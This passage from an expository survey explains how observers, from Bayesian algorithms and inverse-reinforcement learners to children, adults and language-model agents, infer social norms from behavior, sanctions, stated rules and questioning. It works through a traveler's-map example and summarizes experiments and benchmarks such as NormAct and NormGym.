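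Contradictory limits can arise even when the context hasn't changed. The worker may have made a mistake, or the learner may be wrong to assume that three steps of a violation are exactly three times as bad as one. If most of the harm in interrupting people comes from the first moment, interrupting for two steps is hardly worse than interrupting for one. The worker's choices could then look inconsistent even though the priorities never changed. A norm missing from the learner's list could have the same effect, because the learner would have to explain its influence by adjusting the weights of the listed norms.

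One solution is to include the context in the norms. The learner could replace A with two norms, "don't interrupt during the day" and "don't interrupt at night", and give each its own weight. LTL can express such conditions easily. But someone has to know which conditions matter, and every additional norm makes Kasenberg and Scheutz's planning method slower. The observer also needs to see conflicts in each context, because it can no longer use choices made during the day to infer priorities at night.

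*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) offers a simpler solution, in which each reason for or against an action has a default weight that other facts can change. An amplifier increases the weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter removes it. In the paper's example, you have promised your mother that you will eat a piece of cake yourself, but your niece is hungry. The promise has a weight of 2 and the niece's hunger a weight of 3, so with no other considerations you should give her the cake. If an amplifier doubled the weight of the promise to 4, you should eat the cake yourself.

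The learner starts with cases whose correct verdicts are known and uses a genetic algorithm to find weights that reproduce them. A conference abstract with the same title reports at least 95% accuracy under reasonable conditions, and at least 80% when the training data covers only a small share of the possible cases. The method also works with noisy and even inconsistent data. But a newcomer watching a community would first have to work out which of its decisions were correct, since people sometimes break the more important norm.

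Modifiers let the learner reuse a default weight in many contexts, so it needs fewer observations than if it learned every weight separately. But they also make it easier to explain away choices that don't fit. A learner that could add a modifier for each surprising choice would match every past decision and have no basis for predicting the next one.

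## What finite and noisy behavior can identify

A learner that can explain every past decision may still not know which norm is in force, for one of two reasons. The norm may not be identifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data could single it out. Or the norm may be identifiable, but the learner has too few observations. More data of the same kind solves only the second problem, and when a norm is not identifiable, it can make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

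### Norms that allow the same behavior

Cranefield and colleagues point out that, on the traveler's map, a prohibition on going to b straight after a has the same effect as an obligation to go to c. Each trip is as probable under one norm as under the other, even if the traveler disregards norms, so each observation multiplies the odds of both norms by the same number. A learner that initially considers the prohibition twice as probable as the obligation will still do so after a million trips.

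Sanctions don't separate these two rules either, because a traveler breaks both on entering b. They can separate some other pairs, such as "never enter b" and "visit c eventually". These two rules also allow the same trips, but a traveler breaks the second only when the trip ends without a visit to c. Shouts at b are therefore evidence for the first rule, and shouts at d are evidence for the second.

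Adding a road from a to d through e makes it possible to distinguish the prohibition from the obligation. Suppose the non-compliance rate is 1% and travelers choose at random among the routes they consider open to them. A single trip through e is about 150 times as likely under the prohibition as under the obligation. If ten travelers all go through c, their trips are about 1,000 times as likely under the obligation, because the obligation leaves them only that route.

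In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman give a similar example from their robot task. A ban on putting green squares in zone 1 is equivalent to a ban on putting any green block there when the only green block is square. A preference for general rules breaks the tie, but that preference is an assumption, not evidence. Their behavioral scores rate the two bans equally, which is fair for this task but doesn't show how the robot would handle a green triangle.

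### What compliant examples leave open

Even when two rules allow different behavior, compliant examples may not be enough to choose between them. A rule that is looser than the true norm never conflicts with compliant behavior. A rule that is too strict conflicts with it only once somebody does something that the norm permits but the rule forbids. Rules of both kinds may therefore fit everything observed so far.

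In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that some sets of rules cannot be learned from such examples. His theorem is about languages, which he treated as sets of permitted sentences, but it applies equally to sets of permitted trips. The learner sees only permitted trips, in any order, and sees each one at least once. To succeed, it must eventually settle on the right rule and keep it from then on.

Suppose the roads allow travelers to circle back, so that a trip can include any number of visits to b. The community may limit the visits to one, two or any other number, or it may have no limit. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains the proof, which works like this for the traveler:

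1. Show the learner trips with at most one visit to b until it settles on a limit of one.
2. Add trips with two visits until it settles on a limit of two, then trips with three, and so on.
3. If the learner ever settles on "no limit", stop raising the number of visits. The trips then fit a limit, and the learner is wrong.
4. If it never settles on "no limit", keep raising the number forever. The trips then fit the absence of a limit, and the learner never stops changing its guess.

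Every learner therefore fails on some sequence of trips, including, as Johnson emphasizes, learners that prefer simple rules and learners that treat the absence of an example as evidence. The difficulty comes from an endless series of ever looser rules together with one rule that permits everything they permit, however simple or complex each rule is. Explicit negative examples would solve the problem, since a learner that knows a trip with three visits was a violation can rule out "no limit".

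The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of candidate norms. A learner can then always choose the strictest rule that fits, and will eventually be right if the true norm is on the list and every permitted behavior appears. Roy and colleagues set a maximum formula size, which leaves only finitely many candidates.

The theorem also doesn't rule out probabilistic learning, because Gold required success on every possible sequence of examples, however contrived. Suppose that without a limit, 10% of trips would include more than two visits to b. If trips are independent, the chance of seeing no such trip in 100 is about 1 in 38,000, so 100 trips without one are good evidence of a limit. The learner can never be certain, but with assumptions about how the examples arise, Bayesian learners can make their expected error as small as they like from permitted examples alone. Johnson suggests that the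 theorem is about as relevant to children learning a language as Gödel's incompleteness theorem is to calculators. No calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, but the exceptions don't come up in normal use.

Learning norms is harder than Gold's problem in two ways. Gold's learner never sees a violation, but real observers do, and they can't always recognize one. Gold's learner also eventually sees everything that is permitted, while a community may permit things that nobody ever has a reason to do.

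### Norms, preferences, habits and mistakes

The probabilities above depend on assumptions about how travelers choose. Suppose nearly all of them go through c. A norm is one explanation, but there are others:

| Why travelers avoid b | What would change their behavior |
|---|---|
| There is a norm against b | The community drops the norm |
| They dislike b | The road through b improves |
| They are in the habit of taking c | A closure of c makes them try b |
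| They wrongly believe b is closed | Somebody tells them it is open |

As long as nothing changes, all four explanations can predict the same trips. Wrong turns can also make a compliant traveler appear to violate the norm, or a violator appear to comply.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the policy perfectly but assumes nothing about how rational the person is cannot rule out any reward function. This follows from the paper's first theorem, which says that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The theorem holds because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

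A traveler who always takes c could therefore be:

- somebody who wants to avoid b and plans well
- somebody who wants to go through b and always does the opposite of what would achieve it
- somebody who wants nothing and goes through c mechanically.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help identify the reward function. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior the same and hardly changes the length of the description, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The third may be simpler than either. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a planner can be irrational in all of them. An assistant that acts on the wrong reward function can cause at least half the largest possible loss.

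Some of this argument is informal. The simplicity results assume a "reasonable" programming language for measuring description length, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue only qualitatively that a sensible account of a person would be more complex than the absurd ones. The first theorem doesn't depend on the language or on these arguments. Adding norms makes the problem worse because the observer then has to infer the norm as well as the reward and the planner.

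Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how they plan, which observation cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so people must share some of these assumptions. The norm learners in the earlier sections also rely on such assumptions. Cranefield and colleagues assume that travelers choose at random among acceptable routes, and Scobee and Sastry assume that demonstrators make worse choices exponentially less often. These assumptions may be sensible, but a learner can't test them using only the behavior they are used to explain.

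### When rewards and constraints explain the same behavior

Assuming that people plan well rules out the absurd explanations but leaves some ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies agents that maximize reward, with some randomness, while keeping certain averages within limits. It proves that such an agent behaves exactly like one with no limits whose reward includes a suitable penalty. Even unlimited data from one environment therefore can't tell the two apart.

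In one of their examples, adapted to the traveler, a rule allows people to use b on at most 75% of trips. People prefer b by 2 units of reward, so without the rule they would use it 88% of the time. With the rule, they use it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the rule would infer a weaker preference, of about 1.1 units, and no norm. An observer who knows about the rule could conclude only that the preference is at least 1.1 units, because a stronger one would lead to the same behavior.

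Even without constraints, behavior in one environment doesn't fully determine the reward. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it doesn't reveal the reward in situations the demonstrator never reaches, or whether the reward includes potential shaping. For example, suppose travelers lose 5 points on entering b and regain them on leaving. Anyone bound for d who enters b also leaves it, so the loss and gain cancel without affecting their choices, and an observer can't tell whether either exists. But a learner that included these points in its reward function could wrongly predict that people will avoid b when b is their destination.

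Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to predict behavior under every small change to the environment and every change to the constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. A learner can't ensure this match from one environment unless it restricts the rewards it considers, for example to combinations of a few known features that meet a certain mathematical condition.

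Demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments can also resolve the ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environment to watch the expert in next. It first goes through all the available environments in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. This required up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. Some features of the reward still can't be learned if none of the available environments reveals them. The method also assumes that the expert chooses optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. If this assumption is wrong, it adds an error that more demonstrations don't remove.

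*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why it matters whether a learner infers a ban or a penalty, even when both explain the observed behavior. Suppose the route through b is worth 2 points and the route through c is worth 1, but everyone takes c because b is forbidden. A penalty of 1.2 points for entering b would also explain this, since it reduces the value of that route to 0.8. If the routes later become worth 2.2 and 0.8, an agent that learned the ban will still take c, but one that learned the penalty will break the norm, because the route through b is worth 1 even after the penalty.

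The same thing happened in their four simulated grids. In the original grids, agents using the penalty method learned faster. In altered grids with larger rewards, they entered forbidden squares, while agents that had learned explicit bans did not. But these learners knew the reward function. A newcomer who doesn't know what b is worth to people can't tell a ban from a large penalty in the original environment.

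One cautious response is to return every constraint that fits the expert's behavior. Yue, Li and Liu (2024) define this set in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and give efficient methods for estimating it. As in Zhang and colleagues' method, the learner knows the reward and infers that any action earning more than the expert's choices must violate a constraint. The definition leaves other actions unconstrained. Ruling out only the higher-earning actions is enough to explain the expert's behavior, but a community may also forbid things that nobody wants to do.

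### Common behavior and community norms

Cranefield and colleagues describe an earlier project in which an agent could treat one behavior as a norm just because it was more common than another in the same context. By that standard, putting milk in coffee could be a norm, even though people don't demand it of each other.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 trips go through c. If bystanders shout at 2% of the travelers who take c and 2% of those who take b, the shouting has nothing to do with the route, and taking c is probably a habit or a preference. If they shout at 2% of the travelers who take c and 30% of those who take b, people apparently expect each other to avoid b. This difference in rates would be evidence of a norm even if most travelers took b, since people often break norms that are enforced, as drivers do with speed limits.

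An observer also has to distinguish one person's rule from the community's. Watching one traveler many times is much less informative than watching many travelers once each. Suppose that without a norm, 20% of people would always take c for personal reasons and the rest would choose at random. Ten trips through c by the same person are then only about five times as likely if everyone obeys a norm of taking c as they are without one, and a thousand trips would be no better evidence. One trip through c by each of ten people is about 165 times as likely under the norm. A learner that treats one person's ten trips as independent observations would therefore use a factor of about 165 instead of about five.

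Shouts from ten different bystanders probably reflect a shared expectation, but ten from the same bystander may reflect a personal grievance. Cranefield and colleagues' method allows for private punishments but treats them as independent chance events, so a single persistent complainer could distort its results. They suggest giving less weight to an agent that often sanctions trustworthy members of the community.

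### How many observations are enough

An observer who knows how people choose can calculate how much data is needed to identify a norm. Suppose the routes through b and c are equally attractive and the non-compliance rate is q. If there is a norm against b, travelers who disregard it still choose c half the time, so a fraction 1 − q/2 of trips go through c and q/2 go through b. Without a norm, each route gets half the trips. Each observed trip through c therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 2 − q, and each trip through b multiplies them by q.

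It is easier to average these effects using logarithms, because multiplying odds means adding their logarithms. If the norm exists, the average gain per trip is

(1 − q/2) ln(2 − q) + (q/2) ln q

To go from even odds to odds of 100 to 1, the learner needs a total gain of ln 100, or about 4.6. Dividing this by the average gain gives the number of trips it typically needs:

| Non-compliance rate | Trip through c | Trip through b | Trips needed from even odds | Trips needed if the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against |
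|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 1.99 | × 0.01 | 7 | 17 |
| 30% | × 1.7 | × 0.3 | 17 | 43 |
| 55% | × 1.45 | × 0.55 | 44 | 110 |
| 80% | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | 229 | 572 |

When non-compliance is common, halving the share of people who follow the norm roughly quadruples the number of trips needed. This helps explain why Cranefield and Dhiman's learner sometimes preferred the no-norm hypothesis when non-compliance was high.

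These are averages, so a particular learner may need more trips. At a non-compliance rate of 30%, the chance that the odds are at least 100 to 1 after 17 trips is only 52%, because one more trip through b than expected reduces the odds by a factor of almost six. After 35 trips, the chance is 93%.

The number of trips the observer needs also depends on how attractive b is. If only 1% of travelers would use b without the norm, the observer needs about 485 trips instead of 7, even with a non-compliance rate of 1%. If nobody would use b, a trip through c is equally likely with or without the norm, so no number of trips is enough.

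Learning a whole reward function with a guarantee can take far more data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a formula for how many demonstrations ensure that a learner performs nearly as well as the expert. For a reward built from ten features and scaled to lie between −1 and 1, getting within 0.1 of the expert's performance with 95% probability takes about 19,000 demonstrations, and halving the permitted error quadruples that number. These are worst-case figures, so a learner may need many fewer. But the guarantee covers performance only in the environment where the expert was observed, and the learned reward may still be wrong. Under Villin and colleagues' assumptions, halving the permitted error takes only about twice as many demonstrations, and the guarantee covers all the available environments.

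### When the non-compliance rate is unknown

The table assumes that the observer knows the non-compliance rate. Cranefield and Dhiman assume that the observer either knows it or has estimated it accurately. A bad estimate can lead the observer to the wrong conclusion. If the true rate is 30% but the observer believes it is 1%, each trip through b divides the odds of the norm by 100 instead of about 3, and the odds fall on average. After about 44 trips, the observer will typically put the odds at 100 to 1 against a norm that exists, and more trips will only strengthen this mistaken belief.

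Assuming too high a rate does much less harm than assuming too low a rate. An observer who assumes 30% when the true rate is 1% needs about 9 trips, instead of 7, to reach odds of 100 to 1 that there is a norm. If there is no norm, this observer needs about 14 trips to reach the same odds against one, compared with two or three for someone who assumes 1%. An observer who is unsure of the rate should therefore assume a fairly high one and accept slower conclusions.

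An observer can also infer the rate along with the norm. Suppose the observer starts by considering every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then sees 20 trips, three of them through b. These trips multiply the odds of the norm by 88. If the observer had known in advance that the rate was 30%, they would have multiplied the odds by 223. Not knowing the rate weakens the evidence, but a few more trips can make up for it.

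This works only because the observer knows that the two routes are equally attractive. Suppose the observer doesn't know this, and the no-norm hypothesis treats every level of popularity for c as equally probable at first. The same 20 trips then only double the odds of the norm. No number of trips can more than double them, because any share of trips through c that a norm could explain is also a possible level of popularity. Even the doubling occurs only because the norm hypothesis rules out b being the more popular route.

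An unknown non-compliance rate therefore mainly increases the number of trips needed to identify the norm, but if preferences are also unknown, no number of trips is enough.

### Getting better evidence

**Varied environments** can separate rules that are equivalent on one map, as the road through e does, and can also separate a ban from a dislike. If the road through b becomes an hour faster and people still avoid it, a mild dislike is no longer a plausible explanation. Kim and colleagues used the same principle in their maze experiment, combining ten tasks to correct false prohibitions. Researchers can rearrange a maze, but a newcomer usually has to wait for roadworks or some other chance change. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that new environments help only if the observer can assume that people plan in roughly the same way in all of them.

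**Asking members of the community** can provide evidence about situations that have never occurred. A newcomer can ask, "If somebody built a road through e, could I use it?" Even before the road exists, the answer would distinguish the prohibition on b from the obligation to take c. Answers can also supply the explicit negative examples that Gold's learner lacks.

One answer from a person who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and three agreeing answers multiply them by 729 if the informants' errors are independent. At a non-compliance rate of 55%, those three answers are stronger evidence than 44 trips. But if all three informants learned the same false rumor, their answers are no stronger evidence than one answer. People may also describe what they do as what one must do, so asking whether anyone would object to a trip through b is better than asking which way people go.

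Sanctions help an observer most when non-compliance is high, because that is when routes alone are least informative. Suppose bystanders shout at 30% of violations and 1% of innocent steps. At a non-compliance rate of 1%, violations are so rare that sanctions hardly help, and the observer still needs about 7 trips. At 55%, sanctions reduce the number of trips needed from 44 to about 14, and at 80%, from 229 to about 14.

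Sanctions also help when the popularity of the routes is unknown. In the example with 20 trips, the routes alone could at most double the odds. If bystanders shout at one of the three travelers who enter b and ignore the other two, the odds rise by a further factor of 15. Preferences don't explain the shout so easily, since people seldom shout at strangers for preferring a different road. But the observer still has to assume that a shout expresses disapproval and estimate how often people shout for other reasons.

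Stated rules can suggest norms that the learner would not have considered, and can raise their odds before it sees any behavior. In the table, a learner that starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against a norm needs 10 more trips than one that starts at even odds, even when almost everyone complies. A sign forbidding entry to b could make up that difference. A written rule can also cover situations that never arise in the demonstrations, as Sulc's rule about pedestrians did.

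However, a sign doesn't show whether the community still follows or enforces the rule. If half the travelers walk past it into b and no bystander objects, b is probably open to a newcomer in practice. The sign may also leave out exceptions that everybody knows, such as permission to enter at night, which the newcomer can discover only by asking or watching after dark.

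## How people infer rules from few examples and from punishment

The observer of the traveler's map needed between 7 and 229 typical trips to be confident of a norm, but people often settle for one or two examples. They can do this because they already have strong assumptions about what rules are usually like, why others behave as they do and what a punishment is meant to convey.

### What one violation shows about a rule's scope

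Someone who learns that a person broke a rule by dropping litter may not know whether the rule also covers people who walk past litter without picking it up. In Nichols, Kumar and colleagues' *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), adults saw sample violations of a rule and then judged new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a post about the experiments on the blog Judgment Misguided, when the examples showed a person's action causing an outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions that caused other outcomes, but not to failures to prevent an outcome. They applied the rule to such failures only when the examples included some.

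In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), participants who saw a single intentional violation inferred that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it.

Nichols and colleagues explain the narrow reading by the size principle, which favors the narrower of two rules that fit the examples. But under this principle, one example is only weak evidence. Suppose the broad rule also covers omissions, and omissions make up half of its violations. Each example of a prohibited action then doubles the odds in favor of the narrow rule, so a learner who starts at even odds would be 67% confident in it after one example and 97% confident after five.

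People must therefore expect narrow rules from the start. Ayars and Nichols suggest that they learn this expectation. Because most of the rules people come across are about actions, they form an "overhypothesis", a general belief about what rules are like, and apply it to the next rule they meet. If nine in ten familiar rules are about actions, one example raises the probability of the narrow rule to 95%. Ayars and Nichols offer this account as an alternative to an innate bias, which would have the same effect.

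*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) describes Nichols's view that people assume an action is permitted unless a rule forbids it, and that they could learn this from how others teach them. A child whose parent mentions prohibitions but rarely lists what is allowed has good reason to assume that anything unmentioned is permitted. Scheutz and Little's supermarket learner made the opposite assumption.

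May's main reservation about scope is that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. One clear example of a punished omission would correct a learner who expects only rules about actions. But such examples are hard to recognize, as with the customer who left without tipping.

Judgment Misguided argues that the narrow reading makes sense for arbitrary rules but not for moral ones, where people should ask what purpose a rule has and extend or change it accordingly. This is good advice for improving a norm, but a riskier way to identify one, as in the case of the Awá's arrows.

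### Children who see a norm in a single action

Young children can infer a norm without seeing any violation. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) had three-year-olds watch an adult perform an action without using normative language or giving any sign of teaching. The only cue was whether the adult performed the action as if it were familiar or as if making it up on the spot. Children who saw the familiar version thought a norm governed it.

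In a later experiment, Schmidt, Butler and others (2016) studied three-year-olds who saw just one action, and used the term "promiscuous normativity" for their behavior in the paper's title. Paulus and Schmidt, in *The early development of the normative mind*, summarize the finding as a tendency to infer rules from minimal evidence, such as somebody acting intentionally.

On the traveler's map, one trip through c could at most double the odds that a norm exists. So a child who is convinced by one action must already think it likely that adults' deliberate, practiced actions follow norms. That assumption is reasonable when the adults around the child mostly do things the usual way, but it gives little weight to the possibility that an adult simply felt like doing something.

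### Norms as constraints that a group shares

Adults have to separate what a person wants from what the group requires. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people do this by assuming that desires vary from person to person, while a norm applies to everyone in the situation. Observations of different people can then be combined as evidence about the same norm.

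Suppose 30% of diners would return their trays without a norm and 90% would with one. Each diner who returns a tray makes the norm three times as likely, so four of them make it 81 times as likely. An observer who thought the norm improbable, at 20 to 1 against, would now put the odds at about 4 to 1 in favor. The fourth diner's behavior says hardly anything about whether the first one likes returning trays. (The calculation assumes that the diners' preferences are independent, which fails if, say, the tray station is next to the exit.)

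Tan and Ong tested the idea by asking 200 Americans online about two scenes. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table while Casey watches, and Casey either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street in front of Darcy, who either speaks up or says nothing.

For each scene, the researchers divided participants into five groups. Four groups supplied the ingredients for a Bayesian calculation, such as how likely the norm was and how likely Bailey would be to return the tray with or without the norm and the desire. The fifth group, of 49 people for the tray and 51 for the litter, said what they would conclude from the behavior. Tan and Ong then compared these conclusions with the predictions of five models:

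| Model | What determines behavior | Correlation, tray | Correlation, litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Norms and desires, with norms also shaping desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | Norms and desires, independently | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | Desires, which norms shape | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | Desires | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | Norms | 0.384 | 0.461 |

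In both scenes, people thought the norm was less likely to exist after seeing someone break it, and more likely again once the bystander objected. They combined evidence from the violator and the bystander, much as Cranefield and colleagues' learner combines evidence from routes and sanctions.

Tan and Ong prefer the fully connected model, which has the highest average correlation. It also fits participants' separate judgments that norms change both what people want and what they do. But the tray scene supports it only weakly, because a model with no norms did equally well there.

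Tan and Ong compared all these predictions with human judgments and did not separately simulate a community. But each scene had only one actor and one judge, so the experiment didn't test how people pool evidence from many strangers, which is where a shared norm should help most. Many participants were also sure of the norm before they saw any behavior, so the results are better evidence of how people revise their belief in a familiar norm than of how they discover a new one. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a less familiar setting.

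### Punishment as a message

A punishment can work as an incentive, making an action less attractive, or as a signal that the action was wrong. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues designed a task in which the two lead to different behavior. Participants taught a virtual dog to cross a three-by-three grid to a house by following a four-step path around a garden. After each step, the participant could respond with anything from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

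Suppose a teacher trains a dog to follow a path into a house, giving one point for each good step and taking one away for each bad step. A dog that treats the points as signals learns the route and goes inside, but a dog that wants points can earn more by repeating a loop and never going in. It takes three steps along the path (+3), two through the garden (−2) and one back out to the start (+1), gaining two points per lap. A teacher who intended the points as incentives would have to stop the loop from earning points, for example by rewarding only the dog's arrival.

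In the first experiment, 39 participants each judged 24 separate steps. Of these participants, 36 created at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would exploit. The six-step loop was worth 1.2 points on average, on a scale where treats were worth 1. A repeat with 80 people gave nearly the same result whether the responses were physical, such as shocks and treats (36 of 40), or verbal (35 of 40).

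Three further experiments, with 180 participants each, used programs that really learned from the feedback. Some programs maximized it. Others used it to work out which behavior the teacher had in mind:

P(target | history) ∝ P(target) × the product of P(feedback | action, target) over all steps

One version of the program started with all 2,592 possible ways of behaving on the grid and favored those that would explain the feedback. Participants could teach both kinds of program to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the programs that treated feedback as a signal into the house. When a program exploited the rewards for intermediate steps, participants didn't lower those rewards. The pattern was similar when participants taught a virtual child to reach the bathroom without dirtying the carpet.

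People eventually reduce rewards. In another experiment, 41 participants watched a dog perform perfectly for seven days, after which the loop's average value was no longer distinguishable from zero. The virtual learners also had no desires of their own, so these results don't show that incentives are unimportant when an offender gains from the offense.

In the first experiment, 15 participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even a backward one. These rewards marked where the dog was allowed to walk. A norm learner that interpreted the second group's rewards like the first group's would mistake a permission for an obligation.

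Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the message. A learner that weighs sanctions by the harm they cause would underrate a mild verbal reprimand.

### Judging the punisher

People judge the punisher and the punished act together, whereas Cranefield and colleagues' learner assumes a fixed rate of punishments unrelated to the norm. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, model an observer who imagines an authority weighing what it would gain or lose, the harm to the person punished, and how well the severity fits the offense. The observer infers from the authority's choice how wrong the act was and how selfish, biased or concerned with justice the authority is.

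The studies used invented societies with unfamiliar offenses to limit the influence of existing opinions. In one scenario, an authority catches somebody "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of the offender's "jats". In the first study, 358 participants read six scenarios with different background information and gave their opinions before and after learning what the authority did.

When participants knew only that the authority cared about justice, punishment made the act seem considerably more wrong, and harsh punishment more so than mild. The difference between punishing and not punishing was about half as large when the authority was said to care little about justice, and almost four fifths smaller when participants already believed the act was harmless. Participants who believed the act was harmless came to see the authority as less just and more biased for having punished it.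 Those who believed the act was wrong came to see the authority as more just.

The traveler's map shows how this can lead people to disagree. Suppose a guard shouts at someone who enters b. A fair guard would shout at 80% of violators and 5% of innocent travelers, while a spiteful guard would shout at half of all travelers, whether or not they broke a rule. Two observers give the guard a 50% chance of being fair, but one thinks there is a 90% chance that b is forbidden and the other thinks there is a 10% chance.

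| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| b is forbidden, before the shout | 90% | 10% |
| b is forbidden, after the shout | 96% | 21% |
| Guard is fair, before the shout | 50% | 50% |
| Guard is fair, after the shout | 59% | 20% |

If the guard then shouts about something both observers were undecided on, the first will think it 74% likely to be forbidden and the second 58%. They now disagree, although both saw the same events and reasoned correctly.

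Radkani and colleagues' model predicts this kind of polarization. The preprint of *What people learn from punishment* reports three experiments with a total of 1,254 participants, in which people with more authoritarian attitudes started with different beliefs about authorities. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), the more authoritarian participants tended to see punished acts as more wrong and the authorities as more just. A norm learner that adopts one group's assumptions about authorities may therefore learn only that group's view of the norms.

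### Norms that nobody holds

The assumptions that let people learn norms quickly can also lead them to infer norms that don't exist. A child who treats deliberate actions as the proper way to do things will infer rules from an adult's whims. The size principle doesn't prevent this, because a coincidental pattern is more probable under a narrow rule that fits it than under no rule. If the child then corrects somebody for breaking the imaginary rule, a bystander may take the correction as evidence that the rule exists.

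A learner's guesses about rules only have to work in the learner's own community. In Ho and colleagues' study, teachers gave feedback that misled a reward-maximizing learner but worked for one that shared their idea of what feedback is for. Similarly, if adults usually perform customary actions in a practiced manner, children who look for that manner will usually pick out real customs. Even a mistaken guess can be harmless if everyone makes it, because the imagined norm can then become a real one, as happened in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations.

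This defense is convincing for learners who grew up among the people they are watching. It is weaker for a foreigner or a robot, whose assumptions may differ from the community's. Even within a community, people agree only partly. Tan and Ong found that participants varied in how much influence they thought norms had, and they leave open how people still converge on the same norms. In Malle and colleagues' early research, the norm named most often for an everyday scene had 94% agreement, but the eighth most common had only 21%.

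Additional cues can reduce the number of false norms. Malle and colleagues suggest checking whether people perform the behavior uniformly and whether it benefits others. In their ice-cream example, people wait in line in much the same way but eat in many different ways.

A learner can also record how uncertain it is about a norm. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) combines deontic logic with Dempster–Shafer theory to learn norms for particular contexts from people's responses. The theory represents uncertainty as a range. Suppose ten people are asked whether loud talking is forbidden in a library. Six say yes, one says no and three don't know. If each answer counts equally, support for a prohibition is at least 0.6, and it could be as high as 0.9 if the three undecided people came to agree. A single figure of 86%, based on the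 seven definite answers, would leave out the three people who didn't know.

For a context that nobody has described, the range runs from 0 to 1, which would be a good reason for a robot to ask before acting. But a narrow range can be misleading if the sample is unrepresentative. If all ten people come from a group that dislikes noise, their unanimous answer would produce a narrow range around a rule that the library's other users don't hold.

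## How well language-model agents learn unfamiliar norms

Language models also start with strong assumptions about norms, because their training text describes many of them. These assumptions help in familiar situations but make the models' ability to learn hard to measure. If a model is shown people standing in line and then outputs that they are expected to queue, it may have learned this from the demonstration or from its training text.

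### Knowing a norm and learning one

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models on 30 short stories about five norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering in a park. The questions covered what the norm was, whether someone broke it and whether anyone scolded the offender. The two best models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL, answered more than 96% of the questions correctly. The models did worse on comic-strip versions of the stories, and had trouble with stories in which someone punishes bystanders for failing to scold an offender.

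A model can score well without learning anything from these stories. If its training already covered the norm against littering, for example, it can name that norm as soon as a story mentions a park and an empty cup.

Models don't always follow norms they know. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in 550 simulated scenes where they could reach a goal with or without breaking a familiar norm, such as using a crosswalk. When the instructions didn't mention norms, the models reached the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. A general reminder, such as a mention of traffic rules, improved compliance, and stating the specific rule improved it further. For one model, describing the relevant objects in the scene helped more than listing general norms. The models apparently failed mainly because they didn't notice when a norm applied, which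 is a different problem from being unable to learn a new one.

### Fifty arbitrary norms

Li and colleagues designed their NormGym benchmark to test learning. Its 50 norms are too arbitrary for a model to guess from general knowledge, like the taboo on harmless berries in the earlier experiment on silly rules. They belong to four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the left door |
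| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The line at the counter must zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Each color group has its own seating area |

The newcomer enters a simulated café, drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents. Simple planning programs control the others, and one of these programs ignores the norm so that the newcomer can see violations. When an agent breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for one time step. The newcomer has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. It earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for a violation, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

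The learning phase lasts 200 steps. At each step, the newcomer chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm, with a confidence score. It keeps its last guess for the tests and can no longer revise it. Each model is tested in 300 episodes, which for each norm include three in the café and three in another layout.

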